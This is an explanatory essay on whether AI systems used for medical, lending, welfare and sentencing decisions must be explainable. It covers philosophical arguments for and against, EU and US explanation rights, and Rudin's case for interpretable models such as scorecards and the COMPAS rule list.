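Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were developing more lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than those who were not.

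London concludes that where doctors don't understand the underlying causes, they should not give up accuracy to get an explanation. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients a year and can buy either an opaque system that is right 95% of the time or an explainable one that is right 93% of the time. Choosing the explainable system would mean 700 errors a year instead of 500. Some of the 200 extra errors would be missed diseases, and others would be healthy people sent for tests they didn't need. Researchers dispute how often explainable systems are less accurate, but where they are, someone has to show what the patients affected by the extra errors gain from using one.

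London also argues that the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk made correct predictions for patients who would receive the usual aggressive care. The predictions would become dangerous only if a hospital used them for something else, such as deciding who could do without intensive care. London would therefore have each model approved for a specific task, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, after trials that compare it with standard care and measure patient outcomes. This is sensible, but a hospital that saw only a high accuracy figure might never notice that it was using the model for the wrong task.

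The comparison with drugs also implies a high standard of evidence. A randomised trial shows what a treatment does, because it compares patients who received it with similar patients who did not. A model that has only matched the diagnoses in old records has passed a much easier test. Developers also keep updating software, whereas aspirin is the same in every hospital, so a trial of one version of a model may not apply to the next.

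### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, a theory adapted from the older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

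They doubt that an explanation could provide the same assurance. A program that explains dose-AI would also be opaque, so staff would need a reason to trust that program too. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to read, such as the lender's table.

Staff still need a way to tell whether dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma start from four indicators that Durán and a co-author had proposed for computer simulations.

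| Indicator | What to check about dose-AI |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Do its calculations agree with known solutions, and its doses with clinical data? |
| Robustness analysis | Do its results reflect real features of the illness, or a quirk in how developers built the model? |
| History of implementations | Have the methods behind it succeeded or failed before? |
| Expert knowledge | Do cancer specialists judge its assumptions and results to be sound? |

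The list is open to additions. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma suggest that a measure of the system's uncertainty could be another indicator. They also include transparency, and at one point call it necessary, although they present the theory as not requiring it.

Accuracy is only part of reliability in this sense. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using more than 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still considers it unreliable because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of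 knowledge supports reading it from a face.

Few people would defend the face classifier, but rejecting it only because no theory explains it conflicts with the argument from aspirin. If a treatment can be trustworthy before any theory explains it, a lack of theory can't be enough to condemn a model. A better reason to reject the classifier is that it was poorly tested. Durán also doubts that its accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of photos.

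An algorithm can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán points to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. A hospital therefore can't rely only on tests done elsewhere.

Even a reliable prediction doesn't determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and want to put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify believing a result but not acting on it, so doctors and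 patients still have to discuss what to do.

### Meeting the purposes of explanation in other ways

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that the debate is wrong to treat interpretability as the goal. People want to interpret a model for some other purpose, and focusing on interpretability makes them overlook other ways to achieve that purpose. Krishnan considers three such purposes.

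A doctor or loan officer needs justification for believing a model's output, and Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, argues that a reliable process provides it. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan also separates the causes of an output from its justification, much as Zerilli and colleagues do.

Explanation is also meant to prevent discrimination. Krishnan argues that nobody needs to interpret the model for this, because auditors can compare its results across groups and developers can then correct the bias. For example, a regulator could check whether the lender refuses more good borrowers from one ethnic group than from another. This is a strong argument for regulators, since an explanation of a single refusal would be a poor substitute for such a check. It is less useful to a refused applicant, who cannot see the other cases.

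The last purpose is reconciliation, or deciding what to do when a person and a model disagree. Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which features the model considered. A doctor who knows that the model never received yesterday's blood test has a good reason to discount its advice. Buijsman is sceptical, because in experiments, people's decisions improved little when they were told how important each feature was. But knowing that a model lacked a crucial fact is simpler than interpreting importance scores, so Krishnan's suggestion may still work in cases like the blood test.

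Krishnan's method is only as good as its list of purposes, and people also want explanations so they can challenge decisions and find out what went wrong. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

### When an output can be checked

Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that the value of an explanation depends on whether people can verify the output independently. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will take a biopsy, which shows whether the system was right. Robbins therefore sees no ethical need to know that the mole's edge pattern led to the classification. The explanation could still be useful to science, because an unexpected feature might give researchers a new hypothesis about skin cancer, which they could test even if the explanation described the model imperfectly.

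The biopsy is a weaker safeguard than Robbins suggests. Doctors will test the moles the system flags, but they may not test the ones it calls harmless. The biopsy therefore catches false alarms but not missed cancers. Following up the patients would reveal how often the system misses cancer, but possibly too late for some of them.

Hiring is different, because nobody can verify that a system picked the best candidate. Even if the new employee does well, a rejected candidate might have done better. People can only judge such a choice by its criteria, so they need an explanation. But Robbins does not think post-hoc methods can provide one. Using them is like asking an outside committee to guess what the hiring committee considered, without speaking to its members. Robbins advises avoiding opaque models wherever people need to understand the reasons for a decision.

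The argument from tested accuracy is weaker where accuracy is hard to test. London, like Durán and Jongsma, writes mainly about medicine, where a biopsy or the course of an illness often shows who was right. An employer has no comparable way to measure how often a hiring model picks the best person.

### Buijsman's reply on the critics' own terms

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. On this view, a procedure is just if it produces the right result often enough. A criminal trial, for example, should usually convict the guilty and free the innocent. But a model's accuracy describes only the model's performance, and in high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision. Experiments have found that people sometimes ignore a model's good advice and sometimes follow its bad advice.

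The hospital's choice can change if its doctors review every result and explanations help them recognise the system's mistakes.

| Per 10,000 patients | Opaque system | Explainable system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 500 | 700 |
| Errors the doctors correct | 100 | 300 |
| Correct results the doctors wrongly overturn | 100 | 50 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 500 | 450 |

The less accurate system now leads to 50 fewer errors. These figures are invented. If the explanations had helped doctors correct only 100 errors, the explainable system would have ended with 650. Buijsman admits that the evidence for such a benefit is limited, and that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results overall.

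Reliabilists can accommodate this part of the reply by testing the doctors and the system together, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) do in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They hold that a patient is justified in accepting a joint decision if the whole process is reliable. They count it as good evidence of reliability if the team repeatedly makes fewer errors than either the person or the system would alone. In the table, the doctors with the opaque system do no better than the system by itself. Ferrario and colleagues do not treat beating both as essential, since nobody could improve on a perfect system. Two poor decision-makers could also pass the test and still perform poorly together.

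Buijsman also objects that opacity makes errors harder to correct afterwards, and testing the team does not address this. People who contest a decision need to know the part they think is wrong, whether that is the data or the reasoning. One proposal would let people suggest a different decision rule and require evidence that the system's own rule works better. Buijsman points out that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's decision boundaries lie, so it would be hard to say what the alternative had improved. Developers face a similar problem when they look for the cause of a mistake. Buijsman concedes, however, that even a good explanation might not lead to a precise repair, because developers can do little to change a neural network except retrain it.

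### Keeping the opaque system away from the final decision

Buijsman would still let hospitals and agencies use an opaque system in roles where a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the system. A system that diagnoses sepsis does not meet this condition if the doctor merely approves its answer. Buijsman prefers one that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help decide between them. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that doctors already know how to interpret. The system can still cause a mistake by failing to suggest the right test, and the doctor's explanation would not reveal this.

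In another of Buijsman's examples, a health insurer uses an AI system to score each claim. The company automatically pays claims that score high enough, with regular checks on the system's accuracy. An employee examines the rest without help from the system, so every customer whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

A welfare office could copy this design. In a hypothetical case, two districts each have 500 people who are entitled to a benefit. The system pays most of them automatically but refers 100 claims from the first district and 200 from the second to caseworkers, who wrongly reject 10% of them. Ten people in the first district and 20 in the second lose money they are owed. All 30 can get a caseworker's reasons and appeal, which is an advantage over an unexplained refusal by a machine. But people in the second district are twice as likely to be wrongly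 refused, and the caseworkers' reasons would not show this, because the difference arose before any caseworker saw a claim. The office could find it by comparing how often the system refers valid claims from each district. This is Krishnan's remedy for discrimination, and it does not require anyone to explain the model.

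## The case that affected people are owed reasons

A person wrongly refused a loan needs to know something about their own case before they can get the mistake corrected. Knowing that the lender's model is right 95% of the time does not help them do this. Several philosophers argue that decision-makers owe people information about their own cases even when the system is accurate. They disagree about whether this information should be a faithful account of what caused the decision, a justification of it, or just enough detail to appeal.

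### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to score its teachers, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain their scores. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) compares people in this position to Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He can't obey the rules or prove his innocence because he doesn't know what the rules are or what he is supposed to have done.

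Vredenburgh calls the ability he lacks informed self-advocacy. It includes planning around the rules, getting mistakes corrected, and having a say in what the rules should be. Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to the explanations they need for this when an institution has serious power over them that they can't realistically avoid. The right applies to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, although Vredenburgh thinks algorithms might have to meet a stricter version because explanations of them are easier to produce.

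To plan ahead, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcomes the rules reward. A lender could tell applicants that it refuses people who are likely to default, and that heavy debt makes default more likely. This explanation describes borrowers in general, not what happened inside the model. Vredenburgh thinks such explanations also discourage gaming, because they encourage people to become more creditworthy instead of just appearing creditworthy.

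To correct a mistake, people need to know the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for that rule. For example, some employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected candidate who learns only that their credit score counted against them may not realise that the employer took it as a sign of untrustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful. If the employer has to state its reason, the candidate can dispute it.

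Vredenburgh does not think people usually need a detailed account of their own case. In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government looked for overpaid benefits with an algorithm that spread people's income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The algorithm would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and the government could demand money back. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without an explanation of their individual notices.

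Robodebt's rule, however, was simple arithmetic, so a short description of it could be exact. For a neural network, Vredenburgh would let the lender state simpler rules that approximate the model, and these could be wrong for the applicant who reads them. General facts about what makes people repay could also mislead an applicant. If the model responds to postcodes, someone could pay off every debt and still be refused. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and would rule out opaque procedures for high-stakes harms and entitlements if those procedures leave people unable to learn how to comply. The argument therefore requires a justification, a real route to appeal and some faithfulness, because the stated rules have to match how the model treats people in the applicant's position.

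*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) makes the need for faithfulness clearer. It argues that even a reliable algorithm can undermine people's autonomy by hiding how they could affect its results. In the invented lending example, the refusal may be correct, but the applicant would still be better off knowing that paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan. Without that information, they might spend the money on something that wouldn't change the decision.

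Even an accurate explanation can be hard to use without help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates, who would also see enough cases to notice patterns that no single applicant could. This would make the right to an explanation more expensive, but without such help it would mostly benefit people who already have access to a lawyer.

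### Explanations owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) starts from power instead of individual interests. The head of a company that sells a risk-scoring tool to courts can influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no individual could previously do without going through legislatures or courts. Lazar argues that people who govern others must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to hold that power, so a wise and kind dictator meets only the first condition.

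The other two conditions lead to what Lazar calls a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are following proper procedures and have the authority to act. Lazar imagines a town that secretly selects 100 residents to issue penalties for littering and keeps no record of its choice. If one of them orders someone to pick up litter, that person cannot tell whether the order carries any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give these residents any authority.

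Lazar argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, and to the person affected partly as a member of that community. An agency need not explain every decision, but it must be able to explain its system when asked. The public should be able to learn what rules and data the system uses, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and who is responsible. Lazar does not ask agencies to explain the model's mathematics.

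Most of the explanation owed to the public describes procedure, but parts of it must accurately reflect how the system works, because the public needs to know whether the system responds to things that matter. A justification alone is not enough, because even excellent grounds for refusing a visa don't show who made the decision or whether that person had the authority to make it. Lazar also regards the power to challenge decisions as part of legitimacy, so a route to appeal is essential.

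London argues that patients should prefer an effective treatment nobody understands to a less effective one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that clinical trials can verify the treatment, and that patients have good reasons to trust doctors whose interests match their own. Often neither is true when a government or company uses an algorithm to govern people. For example, if a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts a new arrest, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

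Lazar also rejects the suggestion that human decisions would fail the same test. An official can state which procedure they followed and what evidence they used without analysing their private motives. This is a good answer to Zerilli and colleagues, because Lazar asks for the same kind of information about people and machines.

The argument is strongest for governments and for platforms that control much of public debate. It is weaker for a lender with many competitors, which does not act in the public's name and whose applicants can go elsewhere unless every lender relies on the same credit bureau. The argument also gives individuals limited support. Lazar thinks that a person affected by a well-justified decision often has no valid complaint of their own, even when the public can object to how the decision-maker reached it.

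### Duties of consideration

A loan officer who throws away half an application unread treats the applicant badly, even if the officer happens to make the right decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties concern evidence, including whether decision-makers ignore available evidence or rely on evidence it would be wrong to use. Others concern how they act on the evidence, such as which decision rule they choose.

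Opacity makes it harder to fulfil these duties. A lender that cannot tell what its model responds to may be using a substitute for race without knowing it. It therefore needs a faithful account of what drives the model's decisions. A justification written afterwards would not help, because it could sound thorough even if the applicant's evidence had played no part in the decision.

Grant and colleagues consider this a weighty reason against opaque systems, but the duty may not always require fully understanding the model. The invented lender's model has only two inputs, so the lender's staff could see that it doesn't account for whether the late payments date from a stay in hospital, even if its calculation were impossible to follow. They could then look at the hospital records themselves. The duty also doesn't automatically entitle the applicant to an explanation, since a lender could fulfil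 it by considering the application with great care and still send a one-line refusal.

### Why a decision is correct

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that people need to know why a decision is correct, not how an algorithm reached it. They imagine Dave, who has late-stage cancer and comes from a culture where food is central. Chemotherapy might extend his life by a few years, but its side effects would stop him enjoying food, and he sees little point in living without that pleasure. His doctor overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because Dave's ethnicity correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects.

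A faithful explanation would mention Dave's ethnicity, which would not help him or his doctor decide. If the doctor were instead given a justification that pointed out how chemotherapy would affect his enjoyment of food, she would immediately see what she had missed. Muralidharan and Savulescu therefore propose pairing an opaque model with a second system that writes an argument for the model's recommendation. The argument doesn't have to match how the model worked, as long as it gives good reasons that a person can check.

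The second system could write a convincing argument for a bad decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu acknowledge this risk, but reply that any defence of a wrong decision must contain a factual mistake or bad reasoning, which an expert might spot. They also expect developers to make the model as reliable as possible, so that few wrong decisions need defending.

One of their own examples shows a problem with this reply. A bank sends Sam, a black applicant with a credit score of 680, a letter saying it refused him because his score is below 720. The bank typically refuses similar white applicants only when their scores are as low as 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so an expert who read only Sam's letter would find no false facts or bad reasoning in it. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that regular audits can check whether a bank's justifications are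 consistent with each other. Such audits could expose the discrimination without anyone looking inside the model, but Sam cannot make the comparison himself because he has only his own letter.

False justifications can also mislead people who are planning ahead. If the lender blames a short employment history that its model never considered, the applicant may spend two years in a steady job and then be refused again. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that a person makes the final decision and will act on the stated reasons, so meeting the stated standards should be enough. This works only if the loan officer is willing to overrule the model. If the officer usually accepts its advice, meeting those standards will usually make no difference. Their argument also doesn't cover fully automated decisions, because they limit it to systems whose recommendations a person can accept or reject.

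A justification is valuable to people who want to choose well, because they can compare the reasons with their own values. Someone who wants to know whether a bank applied the same rule to everyone needs more than a justification.

Livingston Slosser, Palmer Olsen and Hildebrandt (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, take a similar view of government decisions. They think an algorithm should only have to do what public law requires of officials, which is to give the legal basis for a decision. They propose a test in which a caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official finalises the more convincing draft without knowing which of them wrote it. They intend this mainly for routine cases with many precedents, and concede that it could entrench the vague explanations agencies already give. The test also checks only whether a draft is persuasive, so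 it would not have helped Sam.

### What the law gives a refused applicant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

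Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation. It mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, thought that organisations did not have to reveal which records had most influenced a decision, although doing so could be extremely helpful to someone looking for errors.

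The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which concerned the Austrian mobile phone customer. Austria's data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain its credit assessment. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost. But when the customer tried to enforce the decision, the Vienna authorities considered that the company had already disclosed enough.

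The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a lender could not offer an attractive argument that its model never used, which Muralidharan and Savulescu's proposal would allow. The Court also rejected any national rule that denies access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret, because a regulator or court has to weigh each case.

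EU guidance goes slightly further. According to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the guidance suggests telling people how the organisation built and used a profile, and also why the profile is relevant to the decision. Explaining the relevance is close to giving the reasons for a rule, as Vredenburgh wants.

The right applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects, and Smith (2025) argues in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that this limits its practical value. The Court reduced this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right can therefore still apply when a loan officer signs off on the decision, but it may not apply when the lender gives real weight to other information.

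Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decisions need not be fully automated. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

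Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scorers until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would keep the original date for Article 86 but delay the definition of a high-risk system, on which the article depends. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could use the right to an explanation before the definition applies, and an applicant refused a loan in December 2026 would have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

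In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and a lender cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it, to get a free copy and to dispute any errors.

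Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. People will be able to ask about the technology's purpose, its logic and the outcome in their case. But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. This includes much of what lenders hold about applicants, so the regulations will do more for a rejected job candidate than for most people refused a loan.

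The invented applicant would get different information under each law.

| Law | What the applicant could learn | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | How the lender used their debt and payment records, perhaps with a statement that it would have approved the loan if they had only one of the two problems | Any explanation at all, if a person gave real weight to other information |
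| AI Act, Article 86 | The part the model played and the main grounds for refusal | A dependable start date |
| US federal credit law | That the reasons were high debt and late payments, and which agency supplied the credit report | The fact that paying off the debt would be enough |
| California's regulations | The model's purpose, its logic and the outcome, if the regulations cover the lender's data | Probably everything, because of the exemption for financial data |

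The American notice would be enough for an applicant whose file contains somebody else's late payments, even though it looks least like an explanation. The applicant would see a reason they knew to be false and could ask the credit agency to correct the file. An explanation under the GDPR would be more useful to an applicant whose file is accurate, because it could show them what to change.

### Whether explanations to individuals serve the law's purposes

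In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach argue that a right to machine explanations could sometimes do people more harm than good. They identify four purposes the law has in demanding reasons: to make decisions better and fairer, to provide due process, to respect the people on both sides of a decision as autonomous agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

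Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that reasons serve these purposes largely by influencing the person who decides. An official who expects to defend a decision will work more slowly and carefully, and may worry about their reputation or an appeal. These pressures don't affect a model, so they conclude that explanations aimed at the people affected cannot serve the first three purposes well. But such explanations are very good at making a decision seem legitimate. The researchers consider this dangerous, because people or language models could use persuasive but unreliable explanations to manipulate those who receive them.

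Their warning about manipulation is convincing, and it applies to systems that write justifications without regard to how the decision was made. Their argument about the first purpose overlooks the people who choose and build the model. A lender that knows it must explain refusals has a reason to check its data and avoid inputs it would be embarrassed to disclose. Explanations can also serve due process in simple cases, as the example of the applicant with somebody else's late payments shows.

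Explanations are much less useful when the fault lies in the system as a whole. Smith points out that a correct explanation of why someone was denied benefits may reveal nothing about biased data or the influence of private suppliers. Many people also don't know what rights they have, or that anyone has infringed them. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unworkable or badly targeted, although they accept that explanations are sometimes valuable. A narrower right could focus on people who can use the information, such as an applicant who could correct an error or pay off a debt.

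## The case for simple models over explained complex ones

A right to an explanation still lets a lender use a model that nobody can follow, as long as it explains the results afterwards. Rudin thinks this is a mistake when the stakes are high. If people need to understand a decision, the lender should build a model they can follow. Rudin calls it a myth that such a model is necessarily less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful facts such as debts and payment records, although many developers assume it would be.

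### Why an explanation has to be wrong somewhere

Suppose a lender has a complex model and a simpler program that explains it. If the explanation matched the model for every possible applicant, the lender could use the explanation alone and discard the model. If the lender still needs both, the explanation must be wrong about some applicants. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether it is wrong about them.

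Zerilli's imagined case, in which an explanation cites race although the model never uses it, may have happened in practice. In 2016, ProPublica journalists investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. They fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

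Opaque models also make it harder for people to do their part of the job. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to do so themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out, although they would see this in a model they could read. Staff also have to enter more than 130 facts about each defendant. If they mistype 1% of the entries at random, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file.

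Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Under this rule, the hospital in Alex John London's example could keep its more accurate opaque system unless somebody built an equally accurate interpretable one. Rudin and London therefore disagree less about principle than about how often interpretable models can match opaque ones.

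The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual explanation describes only one decision and can be exactly true. The invented lender's model would have approved the applicant if the applicant had had only one of the two problems. Rudin replies that such explanations may not be useful, because the lender doesn't know whether a given applicant would find it easier to save money or to find a better-paid job. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the explanation false. The case for simple models therefore depends heavily on whether they are as accurate as complex ones.

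### Four kinds of interpretable model

A **points card** assigns whole-number points to each fact about a person and compares the total with a cut-off. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand. The sociologist Ernest Burgess made one in 1928 to predict who would break parole. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant, which shows that a model can be easy to read and still be prejudiced. Software can now choose the facts and points from data, for example by searching for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10.

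A **rule list** is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person decides the result. A **sparse decision tree** asks a small number of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. Older methods built trees one question at a time, and could end up with 200 conditions where five would have been just as accurate. Rudin describes newer methods that look for the model with the lowest value of

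share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of conditions

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a condition only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

An **additive model** has a separate curve for each input and adds up their values. For example, the curve for age might fall steeply until 25 and then level off. A points card is a very simple additive model. One popular type, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

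The hypothetical lender could replace its model with a scorecard that gives applicants one point for high debt and one for late payments, and refuse anyone with two points.

| Applicant | Points | Decision | Probability of default in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | Approve | 0.20 |
| High debt only | 1 | Approve | 0.30 |
| Late payments only | 1 | Approve | 0.30 |
| Both problems | 2 | Refuse | 0.80 |

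The card gives the same four decisions as the model, but it leaves out the probabilities. Its points make a second problem seem no worse than the first, although the first adds 0.10 to the risk and the second adds 0.50. A lender that wanted to accept more risk could not tell from the card how much more it was accepting. The lender could print the probability beside each total, but only because both groups with one point happen to have the same risk. If the risk were 0.20 for high debt alone and 0.40 for late payments alone, no single figure would be right for both.

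An additive model could do worse than the card. If it started at 0.20 and added 0.10 for each problem, it would give the applicant with both problems a risk of 0.40, and the lender would approve a loan with an 80% chance of default. A term for the combined effect of the two problems, which statisticians call an interaction, would add the missing 0.40. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate the data.

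### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as every model f in a class for which

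L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, f\* is the best model in the class, and ε is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong about 20% of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21% or fewer.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric argument that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. If every house in a region is within 10 km of a petrol station, then any circle with a 10 km radius around a house contains a station, and an area with room for four such circles that don't overlap has at least four stations. The same reasoning applies if the houses are complex models, the stations are simple ones, and distance measures how much two models differ. If every complex model is close enough to a simple one, a Rashomon set with room for four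 such circles contains at least four simple models, all of which perform within ε of the best model.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the data enlarges the set of about equally good models. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses a job. No model can predict this from the records, and a very flexible model may fit such accidents as if they were patterns. Developers then have to choose from a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. This is a good reason to expect simple models to do well at predicting human behaviour, where luck matters a great deal.

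The argument depends on simple models being close to complex ones, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves its results only under assumptions of this kind. The simpler model might also be a shorter polynomial, which few loan applicants could follow. For real datasets, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

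In a large set of equally accurate models, two can disagree about the same person. Rudin sees having many models as an advantage because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. A refused loan applicant may disagree if an equally accurate and readable model would have approved the loan.

### COMPAS and a three-rule list

The best-known test of whether a short model can match an opaque one is the comparison with COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS took less than a minute to find the following list of rules in data from Broward County, Florida.

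1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed arrests. Neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in Broward County, while a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67%. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes a version of the data in which about 46% of 6,172 people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time.

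The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could follow it if the company published it. The result mainly shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, which compared interpretable models with standard machine learning methods and found that they predicted reoffending about equally well for many types of crime.

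In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and required the reports to warn judges that the method was secret. With the rule list, a defendant could check the result in a minute and could also object to the rules themselves, for instance because the list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no criminal record.

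### Credit scores

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in explainable machine learning. It told entrants to build an opaque model that predicted whether borrowers would default, and then to explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin says interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

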